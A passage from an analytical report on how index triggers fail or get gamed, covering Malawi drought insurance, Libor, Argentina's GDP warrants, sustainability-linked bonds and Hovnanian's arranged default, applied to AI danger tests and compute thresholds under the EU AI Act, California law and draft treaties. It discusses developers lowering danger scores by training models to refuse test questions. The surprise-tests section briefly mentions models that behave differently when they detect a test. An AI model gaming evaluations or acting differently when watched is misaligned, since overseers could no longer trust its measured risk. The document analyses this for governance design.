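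African Risk Capacity (2016) found that the satellite rainfall readings matched those from gauges on the ground. The error was in the model's assumption that farmers grew maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Many had switched to a 90-day variety, which has less time to recover from a dry spell. Correcting this assumption raised the estimate to about 2 million people. The insurer amended the policy and in November announced a payout of about $8.1 million, which Malawi received in January 2017. The government and its partners had put the cost of the response at $395 million.

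Accounts differ on how the decision came about. Actuarial Review's *Indexing the Future* calls the payout negotiated. Reeves reports that Malawi's finance minister had spoken in September of an agreed $4 million, which suggests bargaining. The insurer told Reeves that it had only agreed to change the reference crop. It confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing a payout decision and, according to VOA, rejected ActionAid's findings. Even if there was no bargaining, the parties changed the index after they knew which result each of them wanted, which removed much of the certainty that a trigger fixed in advance is supposed to provide.

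The corrected estimate was still less than a third of the official count. Part of the gap may be because the two figures measured different things, since the model left out food prices and the lingering effects of the previous year's floods and drought. The insurer had also tuned the model to reproduce past droughts, and a model can fit past droughts well but still be wrong after farmers change what they plant. Training compute can become a less reliable index of capability for a similar reason, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute.

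An earlier scheme in Malawi used a national average of drought as its index. It never paid, because enough rain always fell somewhere to keep the average from crossing the threshold. The country did not renew its policy for the following season, but it later bought another, which paid out in the year of the drought, according to Associated Press' *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024).

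### Why a cautious buyer may want little cover

Farmers have bought much less index insurance than economists expected. In trials in two Indian states, only 5 to 10 percent of households bought rainfall cover, although most named rainfall as their biggest risk. The most cautious farmers were among the least likely to buy. Researchers blamed poor understanding, distrust and a lack of cash. Clarke (2011), in *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance*, showed that a well-informed farmer might also decline to buy it.

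A hypothetical farmer loses $100 in one year out of three. Index insurance also pays out in one year out of three, but a third of the losses go unpaid. Full cover costs $50 a year, 1.5 times the average payout.

| Kind of year | Chance | Result without cover | Result with full cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss, no payout | 5 in 9 | $0 | −$50 |
| No loss, payout | 1 in 9 | $0 | +$50 |
| Loss, payout | 2 in 9 | −$100 | −$50 |
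| Loss, no payout | 1 in 9 | −$100 | −$150 |

The insurance makes the worst year worse, because the farmer loses the crop and the premium and receives no payout. A buyer who cares only about the worst case should therefore buy none, and neither should one who doesn't mind risk, since the cover costs more than it pays on average. Only buyers between these extremes have a reason to buy. Clarke found that for standard models of risk aversion, demand first rises and then falls as buyers become more cautious; with ordinary insurance that always pays for a loss, more cautious buyers buy more cover.

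Clarke also derived a price above which nobody who dislikes risk should buy. Insurance is worth buying only if the average payout in years with a loss exceeds the premium. The invented farmer receives an average of $67 in such years, so the limit is $67, twice the average payout across all years. Clarke then tested real products, using 261 pairs of maize harvests and payouts from 31 districts of an unnamed developing country. The index would have paid nothing for five of the 13 worst harvests. The price limit was about 1.75 times the average payout, while the estimated prices of seven products on sale in India ranged from 1.75 to 5.26 times the average payout. The comparison assumes that the Indian indices were about as inaccurate as the maize index, which Clarke could not check.

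Experimental evidence supports the theory. In *Demand for Weather Hedges in India*, Hill, Robles and Ceballos randomly varied the price and basis risk of the hedges offered to rural farmers. Demand fell as either rose, and appeared to be highest among moderately cautious farmers.

The limit is looser for rare disasters. If an index pays out one year in 50 and the premium is four times the average payout, the cover costs 8 percent of the sum insured each year. The buyer gains on average in disaster years as long as the index pays out in more than 8 percent of disasters. A government could reasonably pay a high multiple for hurricane cover, while a farmer should refuse the same multiple for cover against frequent drought.

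An AI trigger has no premium, but relying on one can similarly leave a government worse off. If the government relaxes other precautions because a capability trigger is in place, and the trigger misses, it will face the danger without those precautions. The people most worried about catastrophe thus have good reason to distrust an inaccurate trigger, unless it is added to the precautions they would have taken anyway.

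### Reducing the damage

One remedy is to scale the response to the index, so that a small error in the index causes only a small error in the response. In the AI example, a threshold of 50 would catch 98 percent of dangerous systems along with half of the safe ones. That would be too low for halting a project but reasonable for requiring closer testing or tighter security, with the halt reserved for higher scores. A graduated response helps little when the index is far off, as it was in Malawi, where the first estimate was less than 2 percent of the threshold.

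A second trigger can catch such failures if its errors have a different source. Some newer weather contracts combine rainfall with temperature, as Actuarial Review describes, which brings the index closer to the buyer's exposure. But neither weather reading would have detected the change in maize variety, whereas a household survey could have. Malawi's official count of people needing food was available in May, when the government had hoped to be paid. However, the government would have helped produce the count that determined its own payout, as with the soft triggers proposed for Jamaica.

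Parties can also set aside a gap fund that pays out when the index has clearly missed a real loss. Clarke calculated that just refunding the premium in those years would move the most cautious buyers from no cover to full cover. He doubted that an insurance company could check such claims cheaply, and suggested that local groups might do it because their members can see each other's fields. The World Bank's pandemic scheme had a similar "cash window" of donor money that a committee could release at its discretion. The window provided $61.4 million to fight Ebola in Congo while the scheme's bonds paid nothing.

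African Risk Capacity had no such fund. Reeves thought it needed one. But the German government, one of its backers, insisted in November 2016 that Malawi's case must not become a precedent for negotiating payouts. A separate fund with written rules could meet both concerns, because it would leave the original contract unchanged. The counterpart for AI would be a standing power to require protections for a model that is plainly dangerous but has stayed below every threshold.

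Recalibration adjusts the index itself. After the Malawi failure, GFDRR (2017), a disaster-risk partnership run by the World Bank, proposed testing the insurer's model by varying one or more inputs and recording how much the output changes. In Malawi, changing the crop input raised the model's estimate almost a hundredfold. An input that influential needs to be rechecked every season, before anyone knows whether the rains will fail. The check itself requires care, because the insurer's earlier investigation had suggested that changing the maize variety would not be enough to produce a payout.

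Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) argues that a model trained on an insurer's actual claims has little basis risk, and that ordinary insurance also disappoints buyers through exclusions and deductibles. Both points are fair, but training such a model requires a long record of losses, which does not exist for AI catastrophes. *Index-based weather insurance for developing countries* (2017) proposes that the state certify that contracts stay within a maximum level of basis risk. An AI regulator could ask for the same, but a developer would first have to estimate how often its test misses a dangerous capability, which requires some models whose dangerous capabilities are already known.

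### Spreading the errors

Gao, Yang and Liu (2024), in *Managing Basis Risks in Weather Parametric Insurance*, treat basis risk as manageable if an insurer holds enough contracts. They simulated 100 contracts over 1,000 years. Each contract had an insured property and a weather station at fixed points on a map, and storms struck random circles. A payout without a loss scored +1, a loss without a payout scored −1, and agreement scored 0. The average yearly error ranged from −0.20 to 0.20 for single contracts but was 0.005 for the whole portfolio, where the error was also much less volatile.

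Much of this follows from how Gao and colleagues built the simulation. Properties and stations were equally likely to be in a storm's path, so the positive and negative errors had to cancel out on average. The storms were also independent between contracts, whereas a real drought affects a whole region at once, and a mistaken crop assumption affects every contract that uses it. They report that more severe events did not increase basis risk, but in their model the same severity threshold determined both the loss and the payout, so greater severity could not make the two diverge.

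They also found that the average error grew as the station moved away from the property, up to about 0.85 times the storm's radius, and then shrank. Beyond twice the radius, a storm cannot cover both the station and the property, so every loss goes unpaid. The average error is small there only because such small storms rarely hit either point.

Diversification mainly helps the insurer. An individual policyholder still "faces binary risk", according to the published version of the study, as quoted in Artemis' *Basis risk a manageable, programmable feature of parametric triggers*. An insurer that overpays one farmer and underpays another may break even, but the second farmer still bears the uncovered loss. Similarly, under AI safety commitments, an unnecessary delay at one developer does not offset the harm from a dangerous model that another has released.

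## How parties game a trigger, and what contracts do about it

Gaming starts when someone gains from a particular reading and can influence it, unlike the miss in Malawi's drought index, which nobody intended. Suppose a developer must delay a model that scores 50 or more on a danger test, and avoiding the delay is worth $100 million. The developer can lower the score without making the model safer, for example by training it to refuse questions like those in the test, at a cost of $10 million a point. Lowering a score from 54 to just under 50 costs a little over $40 million, so the developer comes out ahead. Gaming is profitable up to a distance from the threshold equal to the value of avoiding the response divided by the cost of moving the index one point. Here that distance is 10 points, and above it the delay costs less than gaming.

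### Cliffs, slopes and fines

The parties could make the response grow with the score instead of imposing it all at once. Suppose each point over 50 costs the developer $5 million in extra testing, security or delay. Lowering the score by a point would then cost $10 million and save only $5 million, so the developer would have no reason to do it. If each point over 50 cost $12 million instead, the developer would lower every reading over 50 to the threshold. A gradual response therefore removes the motive only if each point costs the developer less than lowering the score by a point, so a response that costs $100 million in full must be spread over more than 10 points.

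Many contracts use steps instead. With four steps of $25 million, at 50, 60, 70 and 80, the developer is tempted to move the reading only when it is up to 2.5 points past a step. The ranges where this happens still add up to 10 points, but the developer never moves a reading by more than 2.5. A large step does no harm if nobody can move the index, so a hurricane bond can safely let $30 million depend on a single millibar.

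The chance of being caught also matters. Suppose that a developer caught gaming must accept the delay after all and pay a fine. It gains from gaming a reading *d* points over the threshold if

(1 − chance of detection) × $100 million > chance of detection × fine + *d* × $10 million

| Chance of detection | Points worth gaming, no fine | With a $100 million fine | With a $400 million fine | Fine that removes the motive |
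|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 | None is large enough |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 5 | $900 million |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | 0 | $400 million |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 0 | $100 million |

If detection is unlikely, the fine has to be several times the gain to deter manipulation, and a small company may be unable to pay it. Better detection is then the more practical remedy. The arithmetic also assumes that every point is equally hard to move. In practice the first points are often the easiest, so even a gentle slope can encourage slight manipulation, and when moving the number takes no effort, any slope encourages it.

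### Misreporting the number: Libor

The London interbank offered rate (Libor) was a family of benchmark interest rates that determined payments on loans and derivatives around the world. Each day a panel of banks submitted estimates of the rates at which they could borrow. The calculation dropped the highest and lowest quarter of the submissions and averaged the rest. Payments rose and fell smoothly with the result, with no threshold at which they jumped. But because the submissions were estimates, a bank could move Libor at no expense by submitting a different figure.

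On a panel of 16 banks, a bank that changed its submission by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) could move the rate by at most an eighth of a basis point. A trader with $100 billion of three-month contracts would still gain about $312,000 from a move that size.

Traders at the Swiss bank UBS asked colleagues for the submissions they wanted. The *Final Notice* on UBS from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, documents at least 800 internal requests about yen submissions, directly involving at least 17 people, four of them managers. Staff made at least 90 more requests about sterling. UBS also routinely rounded its Swiss franc submissions by a quarter to half a basis point in whichever direction favoured its trading position.

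Barclays manipulated its LIBOR submissions for profit, but it also lowered them during the financial crisis because senior managers worried about negative media comment, according to the FCA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* (2012). A high submission suggested that other banks considered Barclays a risky borrower. An AI developer could have a similar reason to understate a danger score that the press will report, even if the score triggers nothing. The FCA also found that Barclays's submissions stayed high compared with those of other panel banks during the crisis, and that the bank had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009.

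Regulators fined Barclays a total of $450 million and UBS a total of $1.5 billion for manipulating Libor, according to WatersTechnology's *RBS Fined $612 Million for Libor Manipulation*, and Barclays also lost its chief executive. But the fines came years after the conduct began, and a trader who thought detection unlikely had little reason to consider them.

The lasting remedy was to measure transactions instead of banks' estimates. By the time the last Libor panel closed in mid-2023, most contracts had moved to rates such as SOFR in dollars and SONIA in sterling, which central banks calculate from actual overnight loans. Anyone who wants to shift such a rate has to lend or borrow money at a bad price, which soon becomes expensive in a large market.

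Traders can manipulate a benchmark even when it is based on transactions, which are harder to fake than opinions. The main exchange-rate benchmark used trades from a one-minute window each afternoon, and traders concentrated their orders in that minute to push the price. The FCA fined six banks £1.4 billion for failings in their currency business, more than the roughly £757 million it had collected over Libor and its euro counterpart. The benchmark's administrator widened the window to five minutes in 2015, so a trader now has to move the price for longer.

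### Changing the definition: Argentina's GDP

An index can also move because someone redefines it. In 2005 and 2010 Argentina restructured about $94 billion of defaulted debt, and creditors who thought the government's growth forecasts were too low received securities that would pay extra if the economy did better. The contract listed forecast output for each year to 2034. Holders were paid for a year only if real GDP (output adjusted for inflation) exceeded the forecast level and grew faster than forecast. They then shared 5 percent of the excess, up to a lifetime limit of 48 percent of the securities' face value. INDEC, the national statistics office under the economy ministry, measured GDP.

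Argentina paid about $10 billion in total under this arrangement, according to the High Court's judgment in *Palladian Partners & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Another* (2023). It paid nothing for 2009 and 2012, when growth was 0.85 and 1.9 percent, and neither side disputed those years.

The problem arose in March 2014, when INDEC changed the base year for real GDP from 1993 to 2004, starting with the figure for 2013. Statisticians calculate real GDP by valuing each year's output at the prices of an earlier base year, and international guidance is to replace that base year every five to ten years. With the new base year, growth for 2013 was 2.93 percent. The government adjusted the table once, which left the growth threshold at 3.22 percent, and announced that it owed nothing because growth was below the threshold.

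The holders replied that the contract required a fresh adjustment every year:

adjusted table value = original table value × (that year's GDP at new prices ÷ that year's GDP at 1993 prices)

To meet the condition on the level of output, GDP at new prices must exceed this adjusted value. GDP at new prices appears on both sides and cancels, so GDP at 1993 prices must exceed the original table value. The growth condition likewise reduces to growth at 1993 prices. Under this formula, a new base year cannot change whether the securities pay. On the figures the court accepted, output at 1993 prices grew 4.9 percent in 2013, well above the threshold.

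The High Court agreed with the holders and ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), mainly because the wording was clear. It also gave weight to a 2014 public statement by Guillermo Nielsen, who had led the 2005 restructuring for Argentina. He said the securities should pay because the correctly adjusted threshold was about 1.38 percent. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, as reported in the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case*.

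Whether Argentina was gaming the index is still undecided. The holders argued, as an alternative, that it produced the 2013 figure in bad faith, but the High Court declined to rule on so serious an allegation against a state when it didn't need to. The new base year may have an innocent explanation, since the International Monetary Fund had been pressing for one since 2011 because it thought the old method overstated GDP. Still, Argentina owed the money and also chose when to change the base and which year to use. Those choices had large effects. The same change would have cut measured growth for 2008 from 6.76 to 3.10 percent.

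Freezing the definition removes that freedom. In July 2004, before Argentina sold the securities, the White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested that governments could keep a separate series under the old method until such contracts expired. The drawback is basis risk, because an old definition describes a changing economy less and less well. Argentina's expert imagined a year in which output fell 10 percent at 2004 prices but rose 3.3 percent at 1993 prices, so that the country would have to pay in a recession. The Court of Appeal noted that this gap was almost four times the largest in any year since 1950. In this contract, basis risk was probably a smaller danger than letting the debtor redefine the index.

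Even with a frozen definition, someone still has to calculate the figure. In June 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to publish GDP at 1993 prices for 2014 onwards, using a method as close as possible to the old one. INDEC published the figures a year later. In Palladian Partners' *Application Notice* (2026), the holders complain that the new series puts 2013 output at 429 billion pesos, when the court had found 491 billion. The new figure would mean that the economy shrank by more than 8 percent in 2013, which Argentina has never claimed. This is the holders' allegation, not a finding, but it shows how much discretion the measurer keeps even when a court has fixed the method.

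The contract did not provide for an independent recalculation, so the court had to supply one. INDEC never published GDP at 1993 prices for the last quarter of 2013, so the court used INDEC's monthly index of economic activity instead. If the contract had named an outside calculator and specified that index as the fallback, the calculator could have produced the same figure in 2014.

The 2023 order also contains something close to a good-faith clause, which requires Argentina to calculate "for proper purposes, and in a way that is not irrational, arbitrary or capricious". Such a duty can catch manoeuvres that the drafters of a formula did not anticipate, though enforcing it requires evidence about motives or reasoning, which is slow and expensive to collect. The bad-faith argument took up a good part of some 800 pages of written submissions, but the court did not rule on it, and the holders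 won on the formula.

The holders have not received most of the money. Quinn Emanuel's *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (2026) puts the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion, with a further €1.58 billion claimed for 2017, 2021 and 2022. Maza's *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente* (2026) reports that the holders had collected about €300 million from a guarantee by June 2026.

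AI developers have reasons as good as INDEC's for revising their tests, since old questions leak into training data and are too easy for newer models. A commitment could require the developer to run both the old and new tests on at least one model, and to have an outsider convert the threshold to the new scale before anyone knows the next model's score.

### Choosing an easy target: sustainability-linked bonds

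A company that sets its own threshold can face little risk of triggering a response, even if it reports its figures honestly and doesn't change the definition. For example, a sustainability-linked bond pays investors more interest if the issuer misses a target, usually for greenhouse gas emissions. The typical increase, called a step-up, is 25 basis points. The issuer proposes the target and the date of the test, and both affect how much it can lose.

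Take an invented ten-year bond of €1 billion, on which the step-up costs €2.5 million a year.

| Test at the end of | Years of higher interest | Most the issuer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 7 | €17.5 million |
| Year 7 | 3 | €7.5 million |
| Year 9 | 1 | €2.5 million |

If the issuer also has a call option, the right to repay the bond early, it can avoid some of even that.

Targets have tended to be easy. *Pricing of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Feldhutter et al., 2024) estimates the average chance of missing a target at 14 to 39 percent, and finds that investors accept a yield 1 to 2 basis points lower because of the label. On the invented bond with a test in year 7, the lower yield would save the issuer €1 million to €2 million over ten years. The expected penalty would be about €1 million to €2.9 million, so an average issuer would roughly break even.

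*Who Pays for Sustainability* (Kolbel and Lambillon, 2022) identified some issuers with a "free lunch", whose savings exceeded the largest penalty they could face and who could reduce that penalty further by calling the bond. The paper nevertheless concluded that most sustainability-linked bonds give issuers a reason to improve, because investors pay a larger premium when the step-up is larger. Investors also paid a larger premium for callable bonds, which is harder to explain as a reward for commitment.

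Other evidence counts against the cynical reading that issuers set only targets they are sure to meet, because some have missed their targets and paid more interest as a result. Greece's Public Power Corporation missed one in 2022 on €775 million of notes, and its interest rose by 50 basis points, or about €4 million a year, as S&P Global (2023) reported. Enel, the Italian power company that invented sustainability-linked bonds, later missed a target that affected €10.2 billion of its bonds. It owes an extra €25 million a year, in some cases for up to four years, according to GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds*.

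Companies that issued sustainability-linked bonds also went on to decarbonise about seven percentage points a year faster than companies that had not, according to *The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2024). It is hard to credit the bonds with all of this difference, since a company that already plans deep cuts has more reason to issue one.

Enel's penalty was small for a company of its size. A small penalty gives an issuer little reason to cheat, but also little reason to comply. Latham & Watkins' *Sustainability-Linked Bond Issuers Miss Sustainability Targets* says that some step-ups were arguably too small to make companies put their targets first during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In AI, too, a developer facing a mild response will probably report a crossing honestly, but the response may then do too little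 about the danger.

Since then, guidance has become firmer and some contracts have more graduated penalties. ICMA's *SLB Q&A* (2023), published by the trade association behind the market's voluntary principles, advises that a new bond's targets should be ambitious and no weaker than those in the issuer's earlier sustainability financing. Maniam describes an Islamic bond that Johor Plantations, a Malaysian palm oil company, issued in 2024 with two test dates. Missing at least two targets at the end of 2025 adds 10 basis points, missing any target at the end of 2030 adds 15, and an outside reviewer must verify the results. The early date makes it harder for the issuer to put everything off until the end of the bond's life, but missing only one target in 2025 adds nothing. Neither the guidance nor this bond yet shows that targets in general have become harder.

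AI developers are as free as bond issuers to choose their own thresholds, and they sometimes do so after seeing how their current models score. An outsider could judge how demanding a threshold is if the developer published those scores beside it.

### Arranging the event: Hovnanian

In 2018 an American housebuilder, Hovnanian Enterprises, agreed to default on a debt it could afford to pay. The lender GSO, the credit arm of the investment firm Blackstone, had asked it to default and stood to collect on credit default swaps, contracts under which a seller compensates a buyer if a named company defaults. According to IFR's *CFTC steps into debate on voluntary defaults*, GSO had bought more than $300 million of this protection and offered Hovnanian a low-cost loan in exchange for the default.

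A Hovnanian subsidiary would buy $26 million of the company's own notes, and the company would skip the next interest payment on them while paying every other noteholder. Mondaq's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* gives the skipped payment as $1.04 million, due in May 2018, which was just enough to cross the standard swap's threshold. Thomson Reuters' *Opportunistic Credit Default Swap Strategies* (2018) explains that this threshold was $1 million in missed payments, low enough that a company could usually cross it without setting off defaults on its other debts. Crossing it would have cost Hovnanian almost nothing, since the unpaid money would have stayed within the group.

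The deal could also raise the payout. A credit default swap pays the difference between a debt's face value and the market price of the company's cheapest eligible debt. Hovnanian would issue new long-term bonds with below-market interest rates, which trade below face value even when the issuer is financially sound. If they traded at 50 cents on the dollar, $300 million of protection would pay $150 million. In *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (S.D.N.Y. 2018), the court recorded that GSO and Hovnanian expected the new bonds to increase what the swap sellers owed.

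Solus Alternative Asset Management, a hedge fund that had sold protection, sued, calling the plan an imminent fraud in its *Complaint* (2018). Kramer Levin's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* reports that GSO and Hovnanian promised to defend themselves vigorously and that the court declined to block the deal. IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud* notes that GSO had done something similar earlier with Codere and Norske Skog, although both were in some financial distress. Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA, the derivatives trade body that writes the standard swap terms, warned that if such defaults spread, nobody would be able to price the contracts.

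The trigger failed here even though everyone would have reported the event truthfully. Hovnanian missed a payment that exceeded the written threshold, but the missed payment did not indicate whether the company could pay its debts.

Market participants and regulators applied pressure before there was any ruling on whether this was manipulation. In April 2018 ISDA's board said that narrowly tailored defaults could damage the market, according to K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018). The parties then settled, so Hovnanian no longer had to withhold the payment, and no default took place.

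ISDA also changed its standard terms. Under the main amendment, described in Clifford Chance's *Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Amendments Implemented at Last* (2020), a missed payment counts only if it results from, or results in, a deterioration in the company's creditworthiness. The accompanying guidance lists signs that a default may fail this test, including a missed payment that affects only debts held by affiliates, as in the Hovnanian plan. Another amendment stops companies from inflating payouts by issuing bonds at a deep discount. More than 1,300 parties adopted the new terms for their existing contracts before the terms took effect in January 2020.

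The change blocked the tactic Hovnanian used, but it made the trigger less certain. A missed payment of $1 million is easy to check, while the industry's determinations committees have to judge whether creditworthiness has deteriorated. A buyer could also still make a deal with a company in real distress, as in the Codere case, because the company's creditworthiness would have declined anyway. The amendment covers swaps on companies but not on governments.

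For AI commitments, the closest danger is that someone provokes an incident to halt a rival. A clause modelled on ISDA's could exclude incidents arranged to meet the threshold, but someone would have to decide which ones had been arranged.

### Influencing the measurer

A party that cannot change the index may be able to influence whoever assesses it. Companies and banks that issue bonds have mostly paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s, and an issuer that expects a low grade from one agency can ask another. Many investment funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a difference of one notch can rule a bond out for them.

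Mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis are the best-known case. A US government inquiry later found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 had been downgraded. The agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, so fees were not the only cause. In 2015, Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle American claims that it had inflated ratings to win business, without admitting to breaking the law. Congress had told regulators to study a system in which someone other than the issuer would assign the rating agency, but they never adopted one, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

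The Libor investigations give a direct example of parties trying to influence a measurement. Brokers who arranged deals between banks also told the banks where they expected the rate to settle, so they could influence several submissions at once. UBS made at least 330 written requests to brokers at ICAP Europe, and one broker received a bonus of £5,000 a quarter for his efforts, according to the FCA. Royal Bank of Scotland paid two broking firms at least £199,000 through wash trades, which cancel each other out and serve only to generate a commission. The FCA's *Final Notice* on the bank counts at least 23 of these trades in a single year, in addition to earlier ones. These payments were small compared with the trading positions they served, so a measurer's fee is a poor guide to how much money depends on the measurement.

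A measurer's independence depends on who can hire, dismiss and reward it. An AI developer that pays its evaluator, and may choose another for its next model, is much like a bond issuer that pays the agency rating its bonds. Even without a bribe, the evaluator knows which finding the developer would prefer.

### Surprise tests and rewards

Most of these schemes relied on knowing when the reading would take place. Currency traders knew the minute, and bond issuers know the year. Suppose the developer in the opening example could face its danger test on any one of ten dates and would learn which one only afterwards. If lowering the score cost $10 million a point on each date, the money spent on any one date would have only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the $100 million delay. Gaming the test would then be worthwhile only for scores up to 1 point over the threshold, instead of 10.

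Unannounced tests lose their advantage when a single effort to game them has a lasting effect, such as training a model to refuse the test questions. They also lose it when a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test. Surprise works best when the questions are new as well. The test schedules in company policies are mostly predictable, and a company that runs its own tests knows when they will happen.

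A reward for finding that a threshold has been crossed counteracts the measurer's wish to please a client. If a delay would cost a developer $100 million, the developer could still pay one tester more than a $5 million reward to keep quiet. But if 20 people could each discover the crossing and claim the reward, the developer would have to pay each of them at least $5 million, and the total would be at least as much as the delay would cost. Rewards are therefore most useful where many people have access to the evidence.

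Rewards for finding a crossing also create a motive to manufacture one. GSO's swaps were in effect a very large reward for a default, and GSO looked for a company willing to default. Whoever confirms a crossing should therefore have no share in the reward, and the finder should have to provide enough evidence for someone else to repeat the test.

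## Compute thresholds

Training compute is one of the hardest AI indices to game, and harder than a danger test. A developer can get a lower count only by misreporting it or by training with fewer operations, which usually produces a weaker model. Basis risk is the bigger problem, because compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for danger.

### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. The usual estimate for a language model is

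training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. When the model processes a token, each parameter it uses takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more operations each, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these "active" parameters are counted. Training a model with 400 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

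Another method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation (the share of that peak the run achieved). The European Commission (2025) provides for both methods in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, which it calls "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". Nvidia's H100, which treaty drafters use as a reference chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, 16,000 H100s would take about 88 days to train the example model.

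The two methods draw on different records, so an outsider can check one against the other. Utilisation is the easiest figure to misreport. A developer that achieved 50 percent utilisation but reported 40 percent would understate its compute by a fifth.

A rule also has to define what counts as one operation, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants such development halted. The draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the total operations in the format the developer used, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower the count by switching formats.

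### The EU and California lines

The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The example model used nearly five times that much. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, including testing it, reducing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and must supply its compute estimate and the method behind it. Exceeding the threshold does not in itself prohibit anyone from training or releasing the model.

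Under the Act, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, under the part of Article 51 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* include compute, the number of parameters, and the size or quality of the training data.

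The EU total includes computation used for training after pre-training. Recital 111 of the Act, an explanatory passage, counts computation for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (model-generated training material for the same model or another) and fine-tuning.

A company that modifies someone else's model is generally presumed to be the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original used, in which case the threshold for models with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, a figure also given in *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

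This has an odd result for the example model. A modifier who knew the original figure could add as much as 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold, before the presumption applied, while one who didn't know it would reach the limit at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. When the figure is missing, the fallback at least puts the burden on the party that wants to go ahead.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, so the example model would reach only about half of it. The law counts the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a framework for managing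 catastrophic risks. Like the EU's threshold, California's triggers disclosure and risk management requirements but does not require a halt.

### Limits proposed for a treaty

Some proposed treaties would use compute thresholds to prohibit training altogether. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 taxonomy by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set numerical thresholds: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table adds approximate H100 equivalents for the limits on cluster speed.

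| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training regulated above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
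| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The compute threshold in the loosest prohibition is 1,000 times the threshold in the strictest. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and argue that the consequences of setting the threshold too high justify a low one. Their threshold is below the compute used to train models already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP. The draft would allow those models to stay in use but limit further training on any of them to 10^23 FLOP.

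For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and a compute estimate before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The draft allows exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, since a large run can produce a harmless specialised model.

A limit on total operations is hard to enforce on unmonitored machines, so the draft also limits computing speed. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a task. A cap on total memory makes it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small clusters.

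Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of about 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation,

running time in seconds = training compute ÷ (0.4 × 1.58 × 10^16)

This gives about 18 days for 10^22 FLOP and about five years for 10^24. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, the owner of an unwatched cluster could reach the monitored range within weeks but would take years to reach the prohibited one.

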